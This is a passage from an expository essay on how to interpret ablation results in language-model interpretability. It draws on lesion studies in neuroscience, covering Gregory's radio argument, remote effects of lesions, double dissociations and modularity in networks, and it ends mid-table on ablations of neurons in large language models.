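Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the name task recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they ablated everything else. Miller and colleagues varied the procedure and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. The score rose when they cut edges instead of whole heads, and it rose steadily as they computed each mean from more reference sentences. It fell when they used resampling instead of means, and when they ablated at every position. Even with the original kind of ablation, results varied widely from sentence to sentence, and the circuit matched the full model poorly on many sentences despite a good average.

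*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how such choices change the circuit itself. Mahale ran automatic searches on GPT-2 small and the name task with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 returned a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. Two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

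Using a single ablation method lowered the disagreement only to 70.1%, whereas using a single output measure lowered it to 59.4%. The ablation method and the reference inputs together mostly determined the size of the circuit the search returned.

The 73.2% figure overstates the problem for localization because some of the disagreement is only about size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, 27.1% of pairs disagreed, against 38.2% for random circuits. The searches did find something real, but the margin over chance is small. This is one preregistered study by one author, on one old model and one task, and about half of the surviving circuits came from a single output measure.

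Different circuits may also be equivalent. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different edges, but most of these edges also helped on tokens of other frequencies, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Mahale checked for this kind of equivalence and found almost no functional agreement between circuits. The most likely explanation is that Makou and colleagues changed only the inputs, while Mahale also changed the search method. If so, finding different edges in a repeated search is not very worrying, but finding a different location after changing the ablation method is.

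### Matching the ablation to the claim

Optimal ablation is the most cautious way to test whether the model depends on head 9.9, because it replaces the head's output with the constant that does the least damage. If the logit difference still falls, the model depends on what the head conveys about the sentence. Zero ablation suits the broader claim that the model depends on the head producing any output at all. It is also a fair test in a network trained with dropout, which randomly sets parts to zero during training, because later parts have learned to treat zero as the absence of a signal. Li and Janson warn that dropout also encourages redundancy, which makes functions harder to locate.

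A claim about contribution or operation needs a replacement that changes only the information in question. Wang and colleagues replace head 9.9's output with one taken from a sentence about other people, which changes the identity of the name but keeps the information that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for anyone who wants to include the mechanism that determines whether a name should come next. A mean taken over ordinary text would also remove the information that a name should come next, probably with less disruption.

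To test whether a head is specialized for one task, we compare the effects of removing it on different tasks, so the replacement has to be the same for all of them. If we replace the head's output with its mean over name sentences in one test and its mean over sums in another, we remove different information each time, and that alone may explain a difference in the losses. Using a single mean over a broad mixture of text avoids the problem.

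No replacement value can establish exclusivity, which takes ablations of other parts as well.

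## Reading a loss of function: Gregory's radio argument

Suppose a researcher removes a part, checks that the replacement value didn't cause the damage, and still finds a loss. Richard Gregory, a British psychologist best known for his work on visual illusions, used a radio to explain why he thought it was a mistake to conclude that the part's job was whatever the system can no longer do.

### The argument

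Gregory first made the argument in 1958, at an early cybernetics meeting at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He was answering neurologists who see a new symptom after brain damage and conclude that the missing region had been preventing it. A radio may howl when you take out a part, he said decades later in an interview for Web of Stories, but "it doesn’t mean that that part in the radio was a suppressor for howling".

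His reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. Removing a part from a machine leaves a different machine, made up of all the other parts.
2. Each of those parts now works in different conditions, so it may behave differently.
3. The symptom is the behaviour of this altered machine.
4. Parts that do quite different jobs in the intact machine can leave the same symptom behind when they are gone.
5. So the symptom alone doesn't tell us what the missing part did.

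The first three steps are close to Gregory's words in the interview, where he called the damaged radio a "modified total system". He didn't state the fourth, but the conclusion depends on it. If only one kind of missing part could cause a howl, we could infer the missing part from the howl, however much the rest of the radio had changed.

Gregory's argument applies to the loss of a function as well as to a new effect such as the howl. Most lesion studies record a loss, such as Leborgne's loss of speech. A howling radio can't reproduce a speaking voice, so a researcher who tested it only with spoken programmes would record a loss of speech and might conclude that speech was located in the missing part.

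Gregory thought the brain could be analysed, but he doubted that removing a piece of it could reveal what that piece had been doing. In Gregory (1961), *The brain as an engineering problem*, he complained that appeals to a life force yield no predictions, and that the Gestalt psychologists' talk of "organic unities" discouraged further enquiry. In the interview, he said the idea that vision is in one place and memory in another was broadly correct.

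### A circuit that howls

Take an amplifier that multiplies its input by 1,000. A resistor carries a tenth of the output back to the input, where the circuit subtracts it. Engineers call this negative feedback. If *x* is the input, *y* the output, *A* the amplifier's gain and *β* the fraction fed back, then

$$y = A(x - \beta y), \qquad \frac{y}{x} = \frac{A}{1 + A\beta} = \frac{1000}{101} \approx 9.9$$

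Giving up so much gain makes the radio steadier. If the amplifier ages and its own gain halves to 500, the gain of the whole circuit falls only from 9.9 to 9.8.

Now suppose that two wires run too close together, so that a hundredth of the output leaks back and adds to the input. Each trip round this accidental loop multiplies a signal by the loop gain, 9.9 × 0.01 = 0.099. A disturbance of size 1 comes back as 0.099, then as about 0.01, and soon dies away.

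If we cut the resistor, the amplifier's full gain of 1,000 returns and the loop gain becomes 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The same disturbance comes back as 10, then 100, then 1,000, until the amplifier reaches its limit and the radio howls. (This assumes that the leaked signal arrives in step with the input. In a real radio that happens only at certain frequencies, which determine the pitch of the howl.)

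The resistor's operation was to return a tenth of the output for subtraction. The howl comes from the amplifier and the leak, both of which were there all along. With a different leak, the same cut has a different result:

| Fraction leaking back | Loop gain, resistor in place | Loop gain, resistor cut | Result of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Signal about 100 times larger |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.5 | Signal about 200 times larger |
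| 0.01 | 0.099 | 10 | Radio starts to howl |
| 0.2 | 1.98 | 200 | Radio was howling already |

The resistor does the same thing in all four radios, but anyone who named its function after the symptom would call it a volume limiter in the first two, a howl suppressor in the third, and useless in the fourth.

Other faults can produce the same symptom. Radio TV Training School's *Lesson 49*, from a course for radio repairers, gives instructions for repairing a set that oscillates because of a circuit fault. The repairer should first measure the voltages supplied to certain tubes. If they are too high, defective resistors are a likely cause. If the resistors are sound, the repairer should check or replace a group of capacitors one by one. The instructions do not name a component whose job is to prevent oscillation.

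### What the argument rules out

The resistor does stop the radio howling, since the radio is quiet with it and howls without it. Gregory's argument is compatible with this dependence claim, but it rules out inferring from it what operation the resistor performs. "Keeps the radio quiet" describes a consequence of having the resistor there, and we can know that consequence without knowing that the resistor feeds back a tenth of the output.

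Knowing that a function depends on a region is enough for some purposes. A surgeon planning to remove a tumour needs to know whether the patient will still be able to speak afterwards, and can spare neighbouring tissue that speech depends on without knowing which step of speech it carries out. A researcher explaining how the brain produces speech also needs to know which step that is.

The same limit applies to head 9.9 of GPT-2 small. The head does copy names, but inferring this only from the drop in logit difference after ablation would repeat the neurologists' mistake.

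Claims that a part contributed to a function are also less secure than they look. The resistor did contribute to quiet running, because it held the gain down while the radio was intact. But a system can fail after losing a part that supplied only a familiar level of input, like the imaginary head that always writes about 10. Whether this happens in brains depends on how far damage in one place disturbs the rest.

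### Remote effects of brain lesions

Neurologists call such disturbance diaschisis. *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* defines it as a loss of neuronal activity caused by the sudden loss of input from a damaged region, and credits von Monakow with first describing it. Cutting fibres can do similar harm. In *Brain disconnections link structural connectivity with function and behaviour*, Thiebaut de Schotten, Foulon and Nachev (2020) drew on 1,333 stroke lesions and stressed that a lesion also disconnects regions it hasn't destroyed, which can't support behaviour once they lose their input or output.

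If a lesion did nothing but remove a region, we could predict the damaged network by deleting that region from a map of the intact one. *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions* tested this by comparing networks from brains with real lesions against networks with simulated lesions, which the researchers made by deleting the region. The two differed in several respects, so deletion alone is a poor model of a damaged brain. The paper attributes the differences partly to long-term reorganization, which Gregory's radio can't undergo, so they are not clear evidence for his second step.

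The clearest evidence of how remote effects mislead comes from Otchy, Wolff and colleagues' *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). They chose two learned skills, each of which animals keep after a permanent lesion to a particular region, and temporarily silenced that region.

The first skill was pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, which rats had learned to do for a reward. Rats use precise paw movements for this task, and an earlier study had found that they could still do it when tested 5 to 10 days after losing motor cortex. Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats. Performance dropped sharply, although the drug directly affected far less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. Even the weakest dose disrupted the movements of the rat that received it, yet when the researchers later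 destroyed that rat's motor cortex and tested it ten days afterwards, the skill was unaffected.

Drug injections alone would have suggested that the motor cortex carries out the skill, while lesions alone would have suggested that it plays no part. In five other rats, Otchy and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex with light instead of silencing it. The stimulation also disrupted the lever presses, even though it caused no visible movement in a resting rat.

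The researchers used the second skill, the courtship song of zebra finches, to look for the cause. A region called Nif sends excitatory input to another called HVC, which researchers believe generates the song's timing. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides sang much as before when they resumed singing two days later. Another five, with Nif silenced by muscimol, typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds and of adults whose HVC had been destroyed. Injecting the same dose above Nif, closer to HVC, didn't change the song, so the drug probably hadn't caused the babbling by leaking into HVC.

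They then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, activity in HVC immediately fell sharply, then recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. By the second day the song had reliably returned to its old form, and by the third the pattern of activity in HVC was back within its normal day-to-day drift. Across all the birds, greater damage to Nif went with larger changes in HVC. This suggests that HVC could produce the song without Nif, but not while it was adjusting to the sudden loss of input. In a computer model, letting HVC neurons adjust their own excitability was enough to restore the song, though Otchy and colleagues don't exclude other mechanisms.

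They call a region's role permissive if a behaviour needs its activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if the region supplies information or computation that the system can't get elsewhere. Nif looks permissive for a song the bird already knows, but appears to be instructive when a young bird learns to imitate a song. Rats likewise need the motor cortex to learn the lever task. A behaviour can therefore depend on a region with a permissive role, even though the region doesn't contribute what most people have in mind when they locate a skill there.

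The case is stronger for the birds than for the rats. Nobody had worked out which circuits produce the rats' movements, so Otchy and colleagues couldn't watch a downstream region fail and recover. The rats had no practice between the lesion and the test, so they can't have relearned the skill, but a second region that could already perform it may have taken over when the motor cortex was gone.

Neuroscientists had often preferred temporary silencing because it gives the brain no time to compensate, but these results show that it also gives undamaged regions no time to settle. Waiting has a drawback too. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (2023) points out that recovery can make researchers doubt that the damaged area was ever directly involved. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, told Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies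 May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, that the mismatch didn't surprise him. He said the brain operates on several time scales, so any one manipulation may show only part of how it works.

Ablating part of a language model is more like the drug than the lesion, because later layers can't readjust over two days. Waiting therefore can't show that a part was merely permissive. Mean ablation partly substitutes for waiting, because later layers still receive the part's usual level of output.

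### Specific deficits and converging lesions

Defenders of lesion studies can reply that brain damage rarely disrupts everything at once, the way howling ruins everything a radio does. Leborgne lost his speech but kept his comprehension, which a general disturbance should also have impaired.

This is a reasonable reply to the howl example, but a radio can also fail selectively. Suppose the leak is 0.01 on short wave and 0.0005 on medium wave, because the tuning switch connects different wires. After we cut the resistor, the loop gain on short wave is 10 and the radio howls. On medium wave the loop gain is only 0.5, so the radio still works but the signal is too strong, and a listener who turns down the input hears the programme normally. We seem to have removed a short-wave component, though the resistor does the same thing on both bands. A specific loss makes a general breakdown a less likely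 explanation, but the loss may be specific because of the parts that remain.

Lesions in several places that cause the same symptom offer a different kind of support, because we can ask what those places have in common. *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* describes a method called lesion network mapping, in which researchers overlay scattered lesions that seem to cause similar impairments on a map of connections in healthy brains. This may reveal a shared network even if the lesions don't overlap. Critics object that the resulting networks look much alike for very different disorders and may mainly reflect the brain's most connected regions, while defenders say this similarity is overstated.

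In the radio, convergence helps identify the circuit involved but not what each part does in it. Cutting the resistor causes a howl, and so does stripping the shielding from the wires if that raises the leak above about 0.1. An investigator who found both effects would have good reason to suspect the loop that runs through the amplifier and back to its input, and would be right. But the shared symptom would not show that the resistor subtracts part of the output while the shielding keeps the output away from the input.

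### Choosing between models

Gregory's own answer was that a lesion result can be interpreted only with a model of how the system works. Lesions are still useful when the right model isn't known, because a researcher can start with several candidate models and use lesions to eliminate the wrong ones.

Suppose one investigator thinks the resistor suppresses howls and another thinks it provides negative feedback. Cutting it in the leaky radio doesn't show who is right, because both expect a howl. So they first shield the wires to stop the leak completely. If the resistor only suppresses howls, cutting it should now change nothing. If it provides feedback, cutting it should make the signal grow about a hundredfold, and this is what happens.

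That eliminates the howl suppressor but doesn't prove that feedback is right. A third investigator might propose that the resistor wastes 99% of the amplifier's output, which would also cut the gain from 1,000 to about 10 and predict the hundredfold rise. The investigators can test these last two models by putting the resistor back and halving the amplifier's own gain. If the resistor wastes output, the output will also halve, but if it provides feedback, the output will fall by only 1%. A lesion can therefore support a claim about a part's operation if the rival operations predict different results, but the right operation may be one that nobody has listed.

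Animal experiments have produced results that hardly make sense without a model. In the 1960s James Sprague found that cats that had lost the visual cortex on one side ignored objects on the opposite side. They began responding again after he also removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the gaze, on the undamaged side of the brain.

A simple sum can reproduce this. Suppose the right colliculus makes the cat look left whenever its total input is above zero. It receives 1 from the eyes, 2 from the right visual cortex and −2 from the left colliculus, which competes with it by directing the gaze to the right. The total is 1, so the cat looks left. Without the right cortex, the total is −1 and the cat ignores the object. Removing the left colliculus as well brings the total back to 1, and the cat looks left again. If we had considered each lesion separately, we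 might have located looking left in the right cortex and called the left colliculus a suppressor of looking left, though it mainly directs the gaze to the right.

Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, studied this problem on a larger scale. They simulated damage to the network that links the cortex with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex, and worked out where activity fell. Every conventional form of lesion inference, including Teuber's double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures when applied to these patterns. Because the simulation relied on assumed rules for how activity spreads, it shows that the inferences can fail in a connected system but gives little evidence of how often they fail in patients.

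Young and colleagues then tried a more formal method on a small network that reproduced normal visual orienting, its loss after a lesion and its paradoxical return. Given the network's connections, they could use the effects of lesions to infer reliably and in detail which structures contributed to which functions. Their result supports Gregory's argument that interpreting lesions requires a model, and shows that lesions are informative once there is one. The small network was a favourable case, and later researchers tried lesions on a microprocessor, a far more complicated system whose workings are known.

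Young and colleagues concluded that knowing the connections was necessary but not sufficient for inferring function from lesions. The complete wiring diagram of a transformer isn't sufficient either, because all the parts share one residual stream, so the diagram rules out few explanations of how the transformer works.

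## Reading a selective loss: single and double dissociations

After we cut its resistor, the leaky radio stopped receiving short wave but still received medium wave, although the resistor did the same job on both bands. A single selective loss is therefore weak evidence that the missing part served only the lost function. Neuropsychologists have usually looked for stronger evidence in a second patient with the opposite loss.

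### Single dissociations and difficulty

In a single dissociation, a lesion impairs one task and spares another. In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs task A and spares task B, while another lesion impairs B and spares A. These scores come from four patients with reading disorders whom Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, uses as examples:

| Patient | Read better | Read worse |
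|---|---|---|
| KT | invented words, 100% | irregular words, 47% |
| WB | real words, 90% | invented words, none |
| CAV | abstract words, 55% | concrete words, 36% |
| PW | concrete words, 67% | abstract words, 13% |

KT could read invented words and regular words such as "mint", but fewer than half of irregular words such as "pint". KT's case alone is a single dissociation. KT and WB together make a double dissociation, which many psychologists explain by two routes from print to speech, one that looks up whole words and one that converts letters into sounds. On this account, KT lost much of the first route and WB lost the second. CAV and PW are a looser example of a double dissociation, since neither read either kind of word normally.

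Teuber's original definition also required the two lesions to be in different places. Davies points out that cognitive neuropsychologists usually drop this requirement because they want to know whether the mind has separate components, not where they are. The requirement is still necessary for claims about localization.

A single dissociation may appear only because one task is harder than the other. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would conclude that rare words have their own part of the brain. He called such a result a resource artefact. Suppose two tasks share a resource supplied by one part of the brain, and the hard task needs 80% of the normal supply while the easy task needs 40%. Performance on each task is perfect as long as the supply is at or above what the task needs, and below that level it falls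 in proportion to the supply.

| Supply left after the lesion | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 75% | 100% |
| 30% | 38% | 75% |

A researcher who tested only the patient with 60% left would see one task impaired and the other spared, and might locate the hard task in tissue that serves both. But no amount of damage to that tissue can produce the opposite result. If a second patient does well on the hard task and badly on the easy one, difficulty can't explain both patients' results. Teuber held that "conclusive proof" of a specific function requires double dissociation.

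### The conditions of Shallice's argument

Shallice agreed that a double dissociation can exclude a resource artefact, but only if the scores cross over in the right way. Suppose again that two tasks share one part, and that performance on task II falls steadily as damage increases, while performance on task I changes little with moderate damage and then drops sharply.

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
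| Patient A, 30% damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B, 80% damage | 5% | 20% |

Patient A does better on task I than on task II, and patient B does the reverse, so they have opposite dissociations even though both have damage to the same part. B has more damage, which shows in B's lower scores on both tasks. Shallice therefore required each patient to do better than the other on one task, by a statistically significant margin. CAV and PW meet this requirement on their raw scores, since CAV read abstract words better than PW (55% against 13%) and PW read concrete words better than CAV (67% against 36%).

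A normal score on one task and an impaired score on another aren't quite enough to show a dissociation either. If the cut-off is 90%, then 91% is normal and 89% is impaired, and chance alone could produce the difference.

The argument also assumes that more damage never improves performance. Sprague's cats are a counterexample, because a second lesion restored their response to objects they had been ignoring. Davies describes another, a network in which Kello, Sibley and Plaut changed a single setting, the strength of the input to the middle layer. The network did better on new items than on exceptions to the rules it had learned when the setting was below its trained value, and better on exceptions when it was above. If damage can either raise or lower such a setting, changes to that one setting can give two patients opposite deficits.

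A third assumption is universality, that all healthy people read in the same way, and it may not hold. Plaut and colleagues have suggested that healthy readers differ in how much they rely on the meaning of irregular words to pronounce them. The same lesion could then impair the reading of irregular words in one person but not in another. This problem does not arise when both ablations are done in the same model.

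Finally, the argument rules out only explanations that rely on a single resource, and most objections to double dissociation are based on systems with more than one.

### Plaut's lesioned reading network

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, lesioned a network that he and Shallice had built to read 40 words. The network turned spelling into meaning, then meaning into sound. A direct pathway produced an initial estimate of a word's meaning, and a loop through a small group of "clean-up" units refined it. Both pathways processed every word, but concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so the clean-up loop helped them more.

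Removing 20% of the connections in the network's direct pathway severely impaired abstract words and left concrete words relatively intact. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Together the lesions reproduced the opposite deficits of patients CAV and PW, although no part of the network was reserved for abstract or concrete words. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, observe that standard neuropsychological reasoning would have led to the conclusion that each type of word has its own module.

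Suppose tasks I and II both use two parts, P and Q. Task I needs 80% of P's normal supply and 40% of Q's, while task II needs 40% of P's and 80% of Q's. Reducing P's supply to 60% of normal impairs only task I, and reducing Q's to 60% impairs only task II. The scores cross over as Shallice required, even though both tasks use both parts.

We can detect this arrangement by increasing the damage, unless another part takes over. Removing P entirely makes both tasks fail, whereas removing a part that serves only task I would not affect task II. Brain lesions rarely destroy a component so neatly, but an ablation can remove a head's entire output. Partial ablations are also useful because they show how quickly each task declines.

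Bullinaria replied that Plaut's result was less damaging than its title implies. The two lesion sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and he thought the only disagreement was over whether to call them modules. He is half right about localization, because the double dissociation correctly indicates that the direct pathway and the clean-up loop differ. A researcher would go wrong only by labelling one "abstract words" and the other "concrete words", when the pathway makes a first guess and the loop refines it.

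### Rare outcomes of random damage

Plaut chose where to damage his network, but Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that even random damage to a single-route network will sometimes produce opposite deficits. The effects of the lesions form a bell curve, and patients who seem to show a double dissociation may come from its two tails.

Davies describes a larger version of this experiment, run by Plunkett and Bandelow, who trained one network to produce the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. They counted a task as intact if the copy kept at least 95% of the original performance, and as impaired if it kept at most 50%. In 126 copies, regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs were impaired. One copy had the reverse pattern, which completes a double dissociation.

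If we pick two damaged copies at random, the chance that they form such a pair is

$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million}$$

Neuropsychologists look for striking cases to publish rather than picking two patients at random, so even a rare deficit can turn up. If one patient in 13,720 has the rarer deficit, a sample of 1,000 has about a 7% chance of including one, and a sample of 10,000 has about an even chance. The more common deficit would almost certainly appear in either sample. These figures are very rough because they rest on a single damaged copy, and nobody knows whether strokes resemble the random loss of 1% of a network's connections.

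The unequal counts are useful evidence because Plunkett and Bandelow expected damage to a network with two routes to produce the two deficits in more equal numbers. Reporting how often each deficit occurs is therefore more informative than reporting that both exist. A researcher who ablates every head in a model can easily report these frequencies. But one who searches thousands of combinations of heads and reports only a matching pair has the same selection problem as a neuropsychologist who picks two patients from a large collection of case notes.

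### Dissociations that reveal the wrong structure

Even when a system has separate parts and lesions produce double dissociations, the dissociations may not correspond to the parts. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis systematically lesioned a simple electrical system and concluded that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal its modules.

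This could happen, for example, with a lamp and a fan that share one power adapter but have separate fuses. Blowing one fuse stops only the lamp, and blowing the other stops only the fan, which is a perfect double dissociation. Inside the adapter, one component lowers the voltage and another smooths it, but losing either stops both the lamp and the fan. An investigator who relied on dissociations would find the fuses but miss most of how the power is supplied, including the adapter's two separate operations.

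Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, made a similar point about digestion. One person can't eat prawns but can eat peanuts, and another has the opposite allergy. We shouldn't infer that people digest prawns and peanuts with separate systems, because the same system handles both apart from some small chemical differences. Two tasks can share almost all their machinery and still show a dissociation as extreme as you like, provided that each depends on one tiny component of its own. (Removing certain transistors from a microprocessor stops only one game, too.)

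Another of his examples doesn't need even the tiny components. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both use the legs and the right hand. Someone who injures their right hand can't write, but they can pick fruit with their left. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair, but they can't reach the fruit. Both tasks use the same limbs in a healthy person, so the double dissociation arises only because each task has a backup for a different limb. Self-repair in a language model might produce the same pattern by sparing one task after one ablation and the other task after a different ablation.

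Dissociations of this kind can support true claims about dependence. For example, writing depends on the right hand in a way that picking fruit doesn't. But it would be wrong to conclude that, in a healthy person, the right hand contributes less to picking fruit than to writing.

### Reversed association

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner looked for a pattern that would rule out a single process even if that process helps one task and harms the other. For example, a single process might control how cautious a system is. More caution improves a task that rewards accuracy and worsens one that rewards speed. Two patients at opposite extremes of caution would show a crossover, although they differ in only one process.

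Dunn and Kirsner called the pattern they wanted a reversed association. Between some pair of conditions both tasks must change in the same direction, and between another pair they must change in opposite directions. Three patients can be enough:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 80% | 30% |
| Patient B | 30% | 80% |
| Patient C | 20% | 20% |

Patient A does better than patient B on one task and worse on the other, but better than patient C on both. A single variable can't explain all three patients if increasing it always moves performance on a given task in the same direction. A plot of task I against task II across all values of that variable would either rise throughout or fall throughout, and no such curve passes through all three patients' scores.

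Dunn and Kirsner had claimed that a reversed association also implies that the two processes are independent of each other. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this in *Beyond Existence* with a counterexample, to which we add a constant to avoid negative values. Let the first process have strength *p*, and let the second always have strength 1 − *p*². Task I depends on the sum of the two, and task II on the first alone.

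| *p* | Second process | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both tasks improve over the first step, then change in opposite directions over the second. This is a reversed association, yet the first process completely determines the second. So, given the assumption about dials, we can infer from the pattern that one process isn't enough, but not that either process would survive damage to the other, or where either is located.

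### The charge of circularity

Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone objected to the way researchers use double dissociations. To reveal a module, a researcher needs a "pure" case, in which damage has affected that module and spared the rest. But deciding which cases are pure requires a theory of what the modules are. If a patient who can't read irregular words also has trouble with word meanings, one theorist will call the case impure and exclude it, while another will regard the two problems as a single deficit. Supporters of each theory therefore look for purer cases. When a new patient has only part of a supposedly unitary deficit, theorists can split the module in two and continue as before.

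The criticism is fair whenever a theory can accommodate any result from patients. It is less fair to the cases that made double dissociation famous, because some of them contradicted what researchers expected. In the 1960s the leading model of memory held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Davies recounts that when Elizabeth Warrington described KF, a patient with very poor short-term memory who could still learn new material normally, Shallice replied that this was theoretically impossible. KF's scores were only a single dissociation, but they contradicted the model. (The opposite deficit was already known from the patient HM, who lost the ability to form new long-term memories after surgery.) Chater agrees that even a single dissociation is powerful evidence against a model that can't reproduce it.

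In a network, researchers can avoid much of the circularity by deciding on the tasks, the method of choosing parts and the threshold for a deficit in advance, and then reporting every pair of tasks, whether or not it dissociates.

### Double dissociations in distributed networks

A network is fully distributed when every connection makes only a small contribution to every output. In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater asked whether such a network could show a double dissociation. They removed connections, removed units from the middle layer, shrank all the weights and added noise to them. Whichever method they used, regular items survived more damage than irregular ones, and the opposite dissociation disappeared as the networks grew larger.

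Bullinaria attributes this to how networks learn. Regular items support one another during training, because changes that help with "mint" also help with "tint". Training therefore pushes their outputs further past the threshold for a correct answer, and it takes more damage to push them back below it. Items that a network learns early also tend to survive more damage.

Small networks can behave differently because losing a single connection may flip an answer. In one of Bullinaria's networks, which had 30 middle units, many connections each contributed more than the total they fed into, because the other contributions largely cancelled out. A network with 100 middle units had very few such connections. Bullinaria considered double dissociations in the smaller networks to be artefacts, and recommended using tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task strictly needs.

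He also found an exception when he trained a network on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, frequency roughly balanced regularity. Light damage then mostly affected regular items, and heavy damage mostly affected irregular ones. He obtained a true crossover by comparing the removal of units with the removal of connections, at carefully chosen amounts. This took a lot of tuning, but he noted that irregular words are more frequent in natural languages, so real patients might differ in this way too.

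This supports the view that damage to one undifferentiated mass of neurons rarely produces a double dissociation, but it applies less neatly to language models. In a model of the brain, a unit that matters too much is an artefact, because it stands in for many neurons that would fail separately. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small is part of the system we are studying, so if removing it has a large and selective effect, that effect is something we want to explain.

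### What patterns of deficit can identify

Glymour thought neuropsychologists were arguing about the wrong question. He asked which arrangements of components a researcher could tell apart by studying patients indefinitely, and he gave double dissociation no special status in his answer.

His main example has two inputs and two outputs. A normal person can get from either input to either output, which gives four capacities and sixteen possible combinations that a patient might keep. All sixteen can occur if each capacity has its own path, but far fewer can if all four run through a single hub. Suppose a patient can still get from the first input to the first output and from the second input to the second output. With a single hub, both inputs, both outputs and the hub must then be working, so the patient must have the other two capacities as well. So if a patient has lost exactly one capacity,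 there can be no such hub.

Glymour considered six arrangements of this sort and gave a rule for choosing among them. The researcher always picks the arrangement that permits every combination of deficits seen so far and as few others as possible. This eventually leads to the correct arrangement, but the researcher can never be certain that the next patient won't overturn the current choice. Some differences between arrangements can't be detected however many patients are studied. For example, if several paths lead to the same output, no pattern of deficits shows whether some of them first meet at an intermediate point.

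The rule assumes that damage to a component removes every capacity that uses it. Glymour then allowed for partial damage, with some capacities more demanding than others, as in Shallice's resource artefacts. Partial damage to a hub can remove only the most demanding capacity, so the deficits that ruled out a hub under the original assumption no longer rule it out. Glymour called identifying the arrangement from deficits alone "hopeless" under these conditions, unless the researcher has strong independent knowledge of how much each capacity demands of each component.

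His result limits what researchers can infer from behavioural deficits by any method. But they can infer more if they can also measure the demands each task places on a part. In a network, they can do this by reducing the part's output in steps and recording performance on each task at every step.

### Evidence without proof

Davies accepts nearly all of these counterexamples but doesn't think they refute cognitive neuropsychology. They would refute a rule that any double dissociation logically implies separate modules, but he doubts that researchers ever relied on such a rule. Researchers were choosing the best explanation, as scientists do in other fields, and the counterexamples made that choice harder by adding more candidates.

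He expresses the point with Bayes' theorem. Let $T_2$ be a theory with two routes, $T_1$ a theory with one, and $D$ the double dissociation. Then

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

Suppose other evidence makes one route four times as probable as two. If the double dissociation is ten times as likely with two routes as with one, the odds move from 4 to 1 against two routes to 2.5 to 1 in favour. If it is only twice as likely, one route remains more probable. Plunkett and Bandelow's 1.3 in a million is an estimate of $P(D \mid T_1)$, which is of little use without $P(D \mid T_2)$. To estimate that, someone would need to damage a network with two routes in the same way.

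This seems the right way to treat dissociations, although it offers less guidance than Teuber's promise of proof. Researchers have to say which rival explanations they considered and how likely the result would have been under each. Davies argues that the case for separate systems is stronger when two patients with opposite deficits also have damage in different places, because random damage to a single system gives no reason to expect that difference in location.

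### Double dissociations in artificial networks

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) lesioned vision networks to look for this kind of separation between face recognition and object recognition. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) summarize the finding in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* as a spontaneous split into two subnetworks, one specialized for faces and the other for objects. The split came from training, since nothing in the design of such a network reserves units for faces.

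Han and colleagues tested six language models, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. The tasks came from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had two slightly different versions with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For each task, they estimated which MLP neurons contributed most to the right answer and selected the top 0.1%. Then, while the model did each of the other tasks, they replaced the outputs of those neurons with the values the neurons would have had on the other version of the problem.

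| Domain whose neurons they ablated | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

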